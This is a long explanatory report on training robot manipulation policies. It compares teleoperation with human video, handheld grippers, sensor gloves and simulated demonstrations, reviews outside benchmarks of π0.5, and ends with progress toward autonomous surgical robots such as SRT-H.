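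Allshire and colleagues show how much model design matters when the data stays the same. They trained six model variants on 7,000 hours of internal data and gave each one 50 trials at throwing bottles into a bin, loading plates into a rack and turning mugs the right way up. The best variants completed about a third of all trials. The worst completed none, although it differed from one of the best only in how the vision-language part passed information to the part that generates actions. No variant turned all the mugs over in more than 2 percent of trials. A weak result from a large dataset may therefore reflect a problem with the data, the model design or both.

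Toyota Research Institute ran a more controlled comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It compared large behaviour models, Toyota's term for diffusion policies trained on many tasks at once, with policies trained from scratch on one task. The trials were randomised, both in simulation and on real robots, and the people running them did not know which policy they were watching. Pretraining on many tasks made policies more successful and more robust, and let them learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the demonstrations. Performance also rose predictably with the amount and variety of pretraining data. The Toyota and LingBot-VLA results both show that broad teleoperation data makes new tasks easier to teach.

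### The same policy in other people's tests

Physical Intelligence chose the tasks, robots and rooms for its own evaluations, but it published π0.5, so other teams could check such results by fine-tuning the model and running it under their own rules. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested it on GM-100, a set of 100 real tabletop tasks, and on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark. Wu, Wang and colleagues had it sort groceries into a refrigerator. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by China Telecom's AI institute ran it on a simulated humanoid robot. All of these teams first trained the model on demonstrations from their own robots.

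| Test | What the robot faced | Success of π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (simulated) | Trained tasks, tidy scenes | 82.7% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (simulated) | Trained tasks, varied clutter and lighting | 76.8% |
| GM-100 (four real robots) | Trained tasks, new object positions | 13.0% |
| Refrigerator sorting (real) | Familiar objects and starting position | 46.7% |
| Refrigerator sorting (real) | New objects, start shifted by up to 10 cm | 6.7% |
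| LocoManiLab (simulated) | Trained tasks | 67.7% |
| LocoManiLab (simulated) | New tasks in familiar rooms | 13.3% |
| LocoManiLab (simulated) | New tasks in new rooms | 11.8% |

The Robbyant teams' own model shows the same spread, even though they compete with Physical Intelligence and had a reason to tune it more carefully. LingBot-VLA averaged 88.6 percent on RoboTwin's tidy scenes and 16.9 percent on GM-100. Its successor fell from 60 to 13.3 percent on the refrigerator task, or from nine successes to two, with 15 trials per condition.

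RoboTwin and GM-100 differ in several ways that all favour higher scores on RoboTwin, which helps explain the 70-point gap between them. For RoboTwin, the models trained on 550 demonstrations per task, 500 of them from scenes with the same kinds of clutter and lighting as the harder test, compared with 130 per task for GM-100. RoboTwin's simulator also applies the same idealised physics in training and testing, while real grippers slip and real cameras are noisy. A GM-100 trial counts as a success only if the robot finishes every step within three minutes. π0.5 completed 27 percent of the steps on average, which is more than its success rate suggests.

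The policies' performance also varies widely between tasks, which an average over 100 tasks doesn't show. On one of the four robots, LingBot-VLA succeeded in all 15 trials of one task and in none of the trials of more than 30 others. A company could therefore report accurate results that make the same model look nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on which tasks it chose.

LocoManiLab is the best of these tests for separating the kinds of generality, because it more often changes one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues trained 12 policies on 100 household tasks, in two groups of 50, and then tested them on 234. Changes in appearance lowered π0.5's success much less than new tasks did. On simple tasks it had trained on, new textures, lighting, camera angles and distracting objects together lowered its success rate from 84.4 to 78.8 percent. Its success rate on new simple tasks in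 familiar rooms was 12.6 percent. XR-1, the best policy overall, fell from 80.2 percent on trained tasks to 25.2 percent on new ones. The best score on new tasks in new rooms was 15.5 percent.

These figures come from a simulated humanoid that also has to walk and keep its balance, so they are probably lower than a fixed pair of arms would achieve. Fine-tuning on 50 tasks may also have narrowed the models' earlier abilities. Wang and colleagues tested three of the policies on matching real tasks, and the ranking was similar to the one in simulation.

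π0.7 is newer than the model in these tests and, by its developers' account, much better at following instructions. π0.5's scores therefore can't settle how π0.7 would do. But they are a reason to wait for outside results on new tasks before treating the air fryer as typical.

### What RoboDojo adds

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to show where a policy fails and to make scores harder to manipulate. It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, and the team has connected 30 policies to it. The simulated tasks fall into five groups, which test whether a policy copes with changed surroundings, remembers what it saw earlier, works precisely, finishes long jobs and follows instructions for tasks outside its training. The overall score is the average of the five groups, so a policy can't make up for poor memory by doing well on many easy pick-and-place tasks.

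The groups correspond only partly to the four kinds of generality. To test new objects and rooms, Chen and colleagues run half the trials in the first group with changed lighting, backgrounds and target objects, and with up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table. To test new tasks, they provide no demonstrations for the instruction group, although the skills it needs appear elsewhere in the training data. In one simulated task, the robot must pick up objects that it was never specifically taught to pick up. The benchmark does not test transfer to new bodies. The real tasks use three types of robot, but the team supplies 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task on the robot that will perform it.

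On the real robots, evaluators reset the scene by overlaying a transparent picture of the intended layout on the live camera view and moving objects until the two match. Three people then score each trial without knowing which policy produced it. A team that wants a verified place on the leaderboard must also pass a check on hidden layouts and release its trained model, code and videos. Academic institutions run the official tests without company funding. These rules would make it hard to repeat many of the weaknesses in company demonstrations, such as hand-picked tasks and unpublished failures.

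Each policy gets only ten real trials per task, so a policy that succeeds in seven of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Averages over all 18 tasks are more reliable than comparisons on a single task.

### A starting point

In practice, teams mostly use large robot datasets to train a policy that needs fewer demonstrations for the next job. People initially hoped that one model trained on these datasets would eventually work on any robot straight away.

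Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a commercial service built on this assumption. Since October 2026, developers with access to a trial version have been able to upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune the company's latest models and run the result over the internet. According to Physical Intelligence, its partners had different problems (an inside-out garment, an ingredient that fell off a scoop) but tackled them in much the same way. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tried it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to record next. The robot maker Almond, an early user, repeated this cycle for four days to get its robot to smooth the rough edges of spacers used in the robot itself.

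Four days is much less than the months a new industrial robot program can take. But the work has to be repeated for every new product, workplace or machine, and someone has to supply the data each time.

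## Are cheaper kinds of data replacing teleoperation?

Every hour of teleoperation occupies a robot and a person, so doubling the hours requires twice the robots or twice the shifts. Developers have turned to data that need no robot, such as first-person (egocentric) video of people using their hands, recordings from handheld grippers and sensor gloves, and demonstrations that a computer generates in simulation. These cost less per demonstration, but they don't match what the robot will see and do, so they must be converted, which loses information.

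### The price of an hour

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists how the main public datasets were collected. For DROID, 50 people worked over a year to collect 350 hours, or 7 hours per person. AgiBot World used 100 robots to collect 2,976 hours, about 30 per robot. For Egocentric-100K, 14,228 factory workers wore cameras and recorded 100,405 hours. That is also about 7 hours per person, but nobody had to buy a robot or set up a scene.

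Human video also contains more movements per hour than robot data. In one pair of 100-hour samples, Ma and colleagues counted about 45,000 separate movements in the human video and 8,000 in the robot data, because robot arms move slowly and operators pause. Using human video shifts work from recording to processing, which includes filtering, removing duplicates, checking for privacy and estimating how the hands moved. Ma and colleagues describe this processing as computation that only has to be done once. That seems optimistic for privacy, since footage from homes and workplaces shows people who never agreed to its use in training robots.

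In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the shortage of robot data the "100,000-year data gap", because one person would need about that long to read the text that large language models train on. At 240 words a minute without a break, a person would read 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years. That is 877 million hours of reading, while Robbyant's robot training set, one of the largest, has 50,000 hours of data. A thousand robots recording eight hours every day would need 300 years to record 877 million hours.

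The comparison assumes that an hour of robot data is equivalent to an hour of reading, and that robots need as much experience as language models need text, but nobody has established either assumption. A vision-language-action model starts with knowledge from the web, and an hour of video holds far more raw information than 14,400 words, though much of it is repetitive. If Goldberg's figure is the right target, human video also falls far short. HumanNet, a collection of a million hours of video, would cover about 0.1 percent of it. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company that Goldberg co-founded, follows this plan.

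### Turning hands into grippers

A video of someone washing up contains no robot commands, so software has to infer them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, describe how they did this for 50,000 hours of video. For each frame, they need the position of the camera and the three-dimensional pose of each hand. They treat the wrist as if it were the robot's gripper, and work out how far the gripper is open from the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

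g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

Here d_closed and d_open are reference distances for a closed and an open hand, and the software limits g to the range from 0 to 1. Each time step then has 16 numbers, eight per hand: three for position, four for orientation and one for opening. Robot recordings can use the same format, so one network can train on both kinds of data.

Ma and colleagues started with 104,289 hours of footage and discarded about half of it, removing stretches where the hands left the picture, the tracking jumped or nothing happened. The datasets also used different basic conventions, such as which way a wrist's axes point. In a test on 1,000 hours from four sources, converting all the data to one convention raised the later success rate in simulated scenes with new backgrounds from 43.2 to 52.2 percent.

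The inferred hand motion mattered more than the pictures. Ma and colleagues trained one model only to predict what came next in 1,000 hours of video, and another to also predict the hand motion in about half of it. After equal pretraining and training on the same robot demonstrations, the first model succeeded in 13.0 percent of trials with new backgrounds and the second in 34.8 percent. Ordinary internet video is therefore much less useful for training than its volume suggests, unless software can track the hands in it.

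### Hour for hour

*HumanScale* directly compares human video with robot data. Ma and colleagues took a world-action model built on the video generator Wan 2.2 and pretrained copies of it on 100 to 5,000 hours of one source or the other. They then post-trained every copy on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. They measured how well each copy predicted the robot's actions in recordings held back from training, which covered those 15 tasks and 25 new ones.

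With human video, the prediction error L fell roughly as

L = a − b ln D

where D is the number of hours and a and b are fitted constants. Each doubling of the data removes the same amount of error. On the new tasks, the error went from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000. If the formula holds, another improvement of that size would take 50 times as much video again, or 250,000 hours. Robot data did almost as well as human video on the familiar tasks, with an error of 0.0071 against 0.0067 at 5,000 hours. On the new tasks its error stayed near 0.025 however many hours the model had.

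The abstract of *HumanScale* gives larger numbers that are easy to misread. In a sentence about equal amounts of pretraining data, it reports a 24 percent lower error and success rates 52.5 and 90 percent higher. According to the results section, all three figures compare pretraining on human video with no pretraining on either human video or robot data. Compared with pretraining on robot data, human video lowered the error on new tasks by about 20 percent. The success rates come from three tasks on a real robot, where the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5 percent of trials with familiar objects and 90 percent with new ones. The model with neither kind of pretraining succeeded in 40 and 0 percent, so the increases in the abstract are in percentage points. Ma and colleagues did not test the model pretrained on robot data on the real robot.

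The direct comparison therefore relies on prediction error, which Park and Levine found to be a poor guide to success. Ma and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original comparison, later filled part of this gap in *Open-HumanWAM*. They repeated the matched comparison and counted completed tasks on RoboTwin 2.0, the simulated benchmark with 50 two-armed tasks. Each model was trained on 50 demonstrations per task, all in tidy scenes, and was then tested in altered ones.

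| Pretraining data | Success with new backgrounds | Success with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 45.6% | 22.4% |
| 1,000 hours of human video | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 52.3% | 27.6% |

Human video did better than teleoperation data at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 hours. At 100 hours, teleoperation data had a small lead in the altered scenes. A thousand hours of human video also did better than 5,000 hours of teleoperation, which would be a large saving even if human video weren't cheaper per hour.

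One reason for caution is that both sets of models used only head-camera video. Most robot datasets also include views from wrist cameras, which help with close work, but the comparison excluded them. Human video rarely has such views. When Ma and colleagues added wrist cameras during post-training to a model pretrained on human video, its success rate with new backgrounds fell from 46.1 percent to between 33 and 34 percent. A different model design reduced the drop to a few percentage points.

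The human video was also far more varied. Robot data tends to come from a few laboratories (AgiBot World has 106 scenes), so the experiments don't separate the effect of human hands from the effect of seeing more places. Lin and colleagues' work with handheld grippers suggests that the places matter a great deal. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of variety, using two series of human video datasets that both ended in the same 5,000 hours, covering 2,288 tasks. The smaller datasets in one series kept all the tasks, while those in the other covered fewer, down to 62 at 100 hours. Success rose more steeply in the series that started with fewer tasks. Because both series end at the same point, this implies that 100 hours covering few tasks are less useful than 100 hours covering many. A robot dataset recorded in thousands of homes might therefore do much better than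 the ones in these comparisons, but nobody has one of that size to test, largely because of the cost.

### The robot data that remains

Every model in these comparisons still trained on teleoperated or simulated robot demonstrations before its test, but human video reduces the number needed. In Ma and colleagues' tests with new backgrounds, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video succeeded more often with five demonstrations per task than a model without human video did with 50. The reduction was smaller in tidy scenes. With ten demonstrations per task, success was 34.5 percent without human video and 50.1 percent with 5,000 hours of it.

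Robot hands with many joints are a harder case than two-fingered grippers, which use very little of what a human hand does. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of human video, converting the finger movements into commands for a robot hand with 22 joints. The test tasks included separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. As the video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the average task completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 with no sign of levelling off. The error in predicting human hand motion very closely followed the fitted line L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D. The paper defines D as hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. Unlike Park and Levine, Zheng and colleagues found that lower prediction error went with greater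 success on the robot.

Zheng and colleagues did not compare human video with an equal amount of robot data, and they used robot data at two later stages. The first stage used 344 tabletop tasks that both people and robots performed with matching cameras, with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. The second used 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each test task, or 20 for rolling up a shirt. The matched recordings made it possible to use far fewer demonstrations at the second stage. With a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the robot succeeded 88 percent of the time at folding shirts and 55 percent at unscrewing bottles. Models that skipped either the human video or the matched recordings failed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that human video amplifies robot data and doesn't replace it.

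Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *EgoVerse*, using three robots in several laboratories. Adding human video to the robot demonstrations used to train policies improved performance by up to 30 percent, though one robot got worse at packing groceries, perhaps because its arms forced the operators to do the task differently from how people do it by hand. Eight hours of varied human video helped little until the training set also included about two hours of people doing the same task in the same setting as the robot.

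The strongest evidence that the usefulness of human video depends on robot data comes from Physical Intelligence. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0.5 on a few hours of human video per task. Each video showed something missing from the robot data, such as sorting eggs by colour when the robot had only packed them. The share of eggs sorted correctly rose from 57 to 78 percent, and success at tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen rose from 32 to 71 percent.

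Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with versions of the model that had seen less varied robot data. Human video brought no benefit when the model had no robot pretraining, or only a quarter of its variety. Gains appeared at about three quarters of the variety and grew when the pretraining also included other kinds of robot. Even with the full model, human video wasn't always as useful as teleoperation. The two were about equal on the egg task and on tidying a dresser, but on clearing a table, data from the target robot gave a score of 65 percent and human data 25 percent. Data from a different robot arm also fell short of the target robot's own data on that task, so human data may work like data from another unfamiliar robot.

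*Open-HumanWAM* reports the largest mixed experiment. Ma and colleagues trained a second model on up to 14,618 hours of robot data and 45,938 hours of human video, then tested it zero-shot, without demonstrations of the test tasks. The model received an instruction and a picture of the desired result. On 20 real tasks with ten trials each, training on robot data alone gave 40 successes (20.0 percent), and adding all the human video raised this to 61 (30.5 percent). Success rose from 60 to 90 percent at shaking a bottle but fell from 80 to 30 percent at lifting a block.

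The same experiment allows a rough comparison of robot data and human video. In simulation, going from 2,005 to 14,618 robot hours raised zero-shot success from 2.80 to 11.48 percent. Adding the human video then raised it to 13.94 percent. The gain was 0.69 percentage points per thousand robot hours and 0.05 per thousand human hours, a ratio of about 13 to 1. This ratio probably overstates the value of robot hours, because they were added first, when gains are usually easiest. Still, an hour of human video has to cost many times less than an hour of teleoperation to be the better purchase for this purpose.

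After post-training on 50 demonstrations per task, the human video helped more than the extra robot hours, reversing the earlier result. Going from 8,475 to 14,618 robot hours left success in varied scenes at about 71 percent, while the human video raised it to 74.4 percent. More robot hours seem to help most when the robot must act without further training, and having seen many different places seems to help more once the robot has demonstrations of the task.

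The ratio of human to robot data also matters. Human clips made up about three quarters of the training examples. When Ma and colleagues raised the robot share to half, success rose from 19 to 27 percent on the ten harder real tasks but fell from 42 to 31 percent on the ten easier tasks, so the overall average was slightly lower.

Dyna-2 scaled training on human video to a million hours. Ma and colleagues report that as the amount of video grew, the model kept getting better at predicting robot actions and, after post-training, at performing tasks. This extends the trend well beyond 50,000 hours, but training still includes the robot's own demonstrations.

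### Minute for minute

Handheld grippers are a compromise between video and teleoperation. The person holds a copy of the robot's gripper with a camera attached, and a tracker records where it goes. The camera records roughly what the robot's wrist camera will, and the gripper's opening doesn't have to be guessed. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI (2024), which the user closes with a trigger. In *FOMI*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) built one that works like scissors, so the user feels the object directly through the handles. This device can also teleoperate a robot, but the user then feels only the limits of the gripper's travel.

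Three people with no experience operating robots tried FOMI on four delicate tasks: picking up potato chips, inserting a tube, washing a dish and opening a zipped pouch. They averaged 17.8 successful demonstrations per ten minutes with the handheld device and 8.4 when they used it to control a robot. Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on different amounts of each kind of data and ran 88 trials for each.

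| Demonstrations per task | Recording time at the average rate | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 handheld | 14 minutes | 42.0% |
| 50 handheld | 28 minutes | 59.1% |
| 25 teleoperated | 30 minutes | 70.5% |
| 100 handheld | 56 minutes | 78.4% |

Teleoperation did far better than the handheld device with the same number of demonstrations. It also did better when each method had about half an hour of recording, with 62 successes against 52, although a gap of that size could partly be luck. Shen and colleagues didn't test 50 teleoperated demonstrations, so the table doesn't show which method is better after an hour. The recording times also leave out resetting the objects. Without resets, the handheld device was 2.1 times as fast as teleoperation. If each reset took 30 seconds, it would be 1.6 times as fast.

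The result also depends on the teleoperation rig, so a laboratory with a poor rig could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from one with a good rig. The same three people averaged 7.1 demonstrations per ten minutes with GELLO and 3.4 with virtual-reality controllers. At the controllers' average rate, 25 demonstrations would take 74 minutes, and the handheld device could record about 130 in that time. With the controllers, the three people broke or dropped so many chips that only 2 of 94 attempts succeeded.

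The table leaves out the cost of the robot. Several people can record with handheld grippers at once without buying more arms. The recordings also aren't specific to one arm. Shen and colleagues took the pouch-opening policy trained on 25 handheld demonstrations and ran it on another maker's arms, where it succeeded in 15 of 22 trials. Both robots had the same gripper and wrist cameras.

Grippers with two fingers can't record what a full hand does, and for that a glove works better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TouchBridge*, recorded people wearing gloves with a pressure-sensing pad on each fingertip, along with cameras on the head and wrists. The robot's hands had matching pads. The difficulty is that a human hand and a robot hand have different proportions, so copying the position of every fingertip can leave a finger hovering above the object. TouchBridge therefore looks for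 the robot pose x that minimises a sum of errors:

E(x) = E_pose + λ₁ E_contact + λ₂ E_graph + E_smooth

E_pose measures how far the robot's fingertips are from the person's. E_contact measures how far the contact patches on the robot's fingertips are from those on the person's fingers. E_graph measures changes in the arrangement of the contacts, such as the spacing between thumb and finger on a light bulb. E_smooth penalizes jerky or impossible poses, and the λ's weight the terms. When a finger touches something, the software cuts the weight on that finger's position to 15 percent of normal, so that keeping contact takes priority over matching the person's pose. It then erases the person's hands from the head-camera video and draws in the robot's.

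Zhang and colleagues collected 60 demonstrations per task with the gloves and 60 by teleoperation, and fine-tuned the same pretrained model on each set. The tasks were screwing in a bulb, squeezing sauce onto bread, picking up a fragile egg roll and turning a page. The model trained on glove data succeeded in 72.5 percent of trials and the one trained on teleoperation data in 77.5 percent, a difference of four trials in 80. A glove demonstration took 11.7 seconds on average, including resets and failed attempts, and a teleoperated one took 81.7 seconds. In the 12 minutes it took to record all 60 glove demonstrations of a task, an operator would have finished about nine by teleoperation. There is no result for a policy trained on only nine teleoperated demonstrations, but it would probably do worse than one trained on the 60 glove demonstrations.

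TouchBridge and FOMI differ here mainly because teleoperating a hand with 20 joints is so slow. TouchBridge also converts its recordings more thoroughly. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their contact-based method with DexPilot, which matches hand poses, success fell to 47.5 percent. Pretraining mattered even more. The glove data gave 72.5 percent success with Nvidia's pretrained GR00T N1.7 and 6.2 percent with the same network without pretraining. With π0.5, the figures were 38.8 and 3.8 percent. Sixty glove demonstrations can adapt a model already trained to control robots to a new task, but they aren't enough to train one from scratch.

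### Demonstrations without a person

A computer can generate demonstrations continuously in simulation. Most systems start from a few human demonstrations and adapt them to new object positions. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) requires no human demonstrations. The user films the robot's workspace with a handheld camera, takes a few photographs of each object and types an instruction, such as "put the fruits on the plate".

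DREAM turns the film into a three-dimensional scene and works out its scale from the robot's known dimensions. A language model translates the instruction into goals like On(banana, plate), using only a fixed list of relations that the software can check. A planning program then searches for a sequence of picks, places and pushes that reaches the goals, trying many grasps and positions at once, and runs the result in a physics simulator. DREAM keeps only the attempts that succeed, makes more versions of them by moving the objects, and renders what the robot's cameras would have seen. The recordings are then used to fine-tune a pretrained policy, just as teleoperated ones are. Sato and colleagues found that the real robot succeeded more often as they generated more data.

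Another advantage of demonstrations from a planner is that they contain none of the unexplained pauses that made human recordings hard to imitate in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. But the method assumes rigid objects and a static workspace, which rules out laundry, food that changes shape and most of what FOMI and TouchBridge tested. Simulators also differ most from the real world in how they model contact.

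Whether this saves labour depends on how many real demonstrations it replaces. The human effort is nearly all in the set-up, so generated data breaks even when

n = s / t

where s is the set-up time, t is the time to teleoperate one demonstration, and n is the number of teleoperated demonstrations that would give the same success. If setting up a workspace took an hour, and a demonstration took 71 seconds as in FOMI, n would be about 50. That happens to be the number per room after which Lin and colleagues saw little further benefit. On those assumptions, simulation would only just pay for itself in each new room, and a person with a handheld gripper could record the same 50 in half the time. It becomes a much better deal if one scan can serve many tasks, or if the set-up shrinks to a few minutes.

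### Substitute or supplement?

Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence made the best-known case against relying on such data in a 2025 essay, *Sporks of AGI*. A spork combines a spoon and a fork and does neither job well. Levine uses the name for human video, handheld grippers and simulation, which he calls surrogate data. He argues that a policy can learn from them only where the surrogate and the real robot overlap, and that researchers have to build that overlap by hand. They can widen it by hiding the differences, for example by painting a robot over a person's arm in a video, but this also hides information the policy could have used. Levine expects the problem to get worse as models improve, because better models more easily tell the two sources apart. He accepts surrogate data as a source of extra knowledge alongside a large body of real robot experience, much as robots already learn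 from web text.

The results since then support the essay's conclusion better than its reasoning. The study by Kareer and colleagues, which Levine co-authored, found that the model's internal representations of human and robot data grew more alike as its pretraining became more varied. That is the opposite of what Levine predicted in the essay for better models. But the variety came from robot data, and the human video was useless without it, which fits the view that human video is a supplement. TouchBridge is harder to reconcile with the essay, because it hides the differences in the way Levine warns about and loses only five percentage points on four difficult tasks.

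*HumanScale* presents the rival view, in which human video provides breadth during pretraining and teleoperation is mainly for post-training, where the robot learns to use its own body. The matched comparisons support this view up to 5,000 hours, as long as the robot receives demonstrations of each task afterwards. The view fits less well with the zero-shot results in *Open-HumanWAM*, where an extra hour of robot data helped as much as many hours of human data. A company willing to record 50 demonstrations for every new task can probably do most of its pretraining on human video. One that wants a robot to do new tasks without demonstrations still has good reason to pay for large-scale teleoperation. No matched comparison goes beyond 5,000 hours, a tenth of what Robbyant used, so the effect of robot data may also be different at the scale companies now work with.

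Cheaper kinds of data have greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed per task. None of them has removed the need for a policy first trained on robot data, or for a few demonstrations on the robot itself when the task is precise. The price comparison hardly applies in surgery, where the recordings come from operations that would happen anyway.

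## Can surgeons' recordings teach a robot to operate?

Surgeons carried out about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025, according to company figures quoted in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The surgeon teleoperates the robot throughout, so it could log every operation as a demonstration at almost no extra cost. If each operation lasted an hour, one year of recordings would be about 60 times as long as the 50,000 hours in Robbyant's training set.

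Researchers have had almost none of this. For more than a decade, their main public dataset of surgical demonstrations, JIGSAWS, contained about three hours.

### Why surgical data is scarce and hard to learn from

In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the shortage to safety rules, ethics review, patient privacy and the difficulty of getting joint positions out of proprietary machines. Surgical videos are much easier to find, but they don't include a record of the robot's movements. Many laboratories therefore use the da Vinci Research Kit, a da Vinci robot with controls that researchers can program, and record themselves working on silicone models or animal organs.

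Surgical tasks are also harder to learn than household ones. Organs stretch, slide and bleed, and the only view may come through an endoscope, a thin camera inside the body. Nobody can undo a cut through the wrong duct, whereas a household robot can often pick up a cup it has dropped. Researchers also can't ask surgeons to make mistakes on patients to teach a policy how to recover.

The recorded position of an instrument's tip can also be wrong, by an amount that changes over time. Motors outside the body move the tip by pulling on thin cables, which stretch and wear, and the sensors measure the motors' positions rather than the tip's. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University therefore train policies to output movements relative to the tip's current position, such as two millimetres to the left, because most of the error cancels out over a short movement.

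### How autonomous are surgical robots now?

Roboticists grade surgical autonomy from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 1, robot assistance, the surgeon controls every movement and the robot helps. At Level 2, task autonomy, the robot carries out a task the surgeon has defined. A Level 3 robot also plans the task, and the surgeon approves the plan. A Level 4 robot makes decisions during the operation under a surgeon's supervision.

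According to a 2026 review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, of 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, 86 percent were at Level 1, three robots were at Level 3 and none was higher. The Level 3 robots take prostate biopsies, mill bone for joint replacements and harvest hair follicles. AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet, is at Level 2 because it follows a plan that the surgeon draws up. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, puts most commercial systems at Level 0, apparently because it doesn't count steadying and scaling the surgeon's movements as assistance. Under either classification, the robots that surgeons use for most abdominal operations don't operate by themselves.

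### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

In 2022, a robot called STAR autonomously stitched intestine in four live pigs. It needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. For *SRT-H*, published in *Science Robotics* in July 2025, Kim, Chen and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations instead.

SRT-H performs the middle part of a gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon closes off two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, and cuts them. The team divides this part into 17 steps. The robot first grasps the gallbladder. It then places three clips on each tube and cuts it once, returning to a starting position after each clip and each cut.

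Two networks control the robot. Every three seconds, the upper network takes the five most recent endoscope images and produces an instruction for the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also detects whether something has gone wrong and, if so, selects a correction such as "move the right gripper away from me". The lower network receives either the instruction or the correction, along with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the instruments, and outputs about two seconds of movement.

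The training data had to contain mistakes for this to work. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, about 20 hours in total, on gallbladders from 34 pigs. For a recovery, the operator started with an instrument in the wrong place and then corrected its position. To get many recordings from one organ, the operators used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. They made a real cut only in the last repetition, and software edited the other recordings so that the scissors appeared to close.

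Two research assistants with no clinical role, trained by a surgical resident, made the recordings that SRT-H learned from, and one of them made 94 percent, although Axel Krieger, the project's senior researcher, told Science Friday that the robot learned from watching expert surgeons (*A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself*, 2025). SRT-H is good evidence that teleoperated demonstrations can teach a robot a surgical step, but it doesn't show that recordings of ordinary operations can.

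The policy completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It corrected itself six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science. In one video, the clip applier reaches around both tubes, and the upper network redirects it to one. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that this network chose the right correction only 70 percent of the time. A wrong choice usually matters little, though, when the network can choose again three seconds later. In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took 41 percent longer.

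The experiment left out much of what makes the operation difficult. The organs were outside the body (ex vivo), so they didn't bleed or move with the animal's breathing. People had already dissected the tissue to expose the duct and the artery, and they also loaded the clips and swapped the instruments. In the recording set-up, a third robot arm held the gallbladder almost upright, a clamp kept bile from leaking out, and the team excluded about 10 percent of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. The task did not include separating the gallbladder from the liver.

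Eight successes also say little about how often the robot would fail. If p is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − p)⁸. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

A robot that fails in almost a third of operations could therefore have produced this record with some luck. Counting steps instead of operations doesn't change this. The robot completed 136 steps without a failure, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 2.2 percent per step, or 31 percent over the 17 steps of an operation. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100 operations fail would take about 300 successes in a row, and the result would hold only for gallbladders prepared in the same way.

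### Do bigger models help?

SutureBot is a benchmark with about six hours of teleoperated suturing on a silicone pad. The robot has to pick up a needle, pass it to the other instrument, push it through both sides of a cut, pull it out and tie a knot. SutureBot compares three general-purpose vision-language-action models, including π0, with the much smaller ACT policy. ACT learned only from the SutureBot demonstrations, yet it did significantly better than all three.

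This seems surprising given the earlier evidence that broad pretraining makes new tasks easier to teach. Nelson and colleagues attribute it to how much surgery differs from the pretraining tasks. A model trained on thousands of hours of folding and sorting has learned little about thin instruments, endoscope images or tissue that deforms.

To test this explanation, they built Open-H-Embodiment, a surgical dataset released in April 2026. It contains 780 hours of video with matching robot movements, from 20 kinds of robot and more than 50 institutions. Most of it comes from one company, CMR Surgical, which contributed 489 hours of operations on patients with its Versius robot. Only three hours come from live animals.

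The Versius recordings are the closest thing researchers have to logs of ordinary operations. According to *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), they include the positions of the surgeon's two hand controllers, how far each movement is scaled down, and whether the surgeon is pressing the clutch, which disconnects the controllers so the surgeon can reposition their hands. Without the clutch signal, a policy would learn from hand movements that didn't move the instruments. The set includes 99 gallbladder operations.

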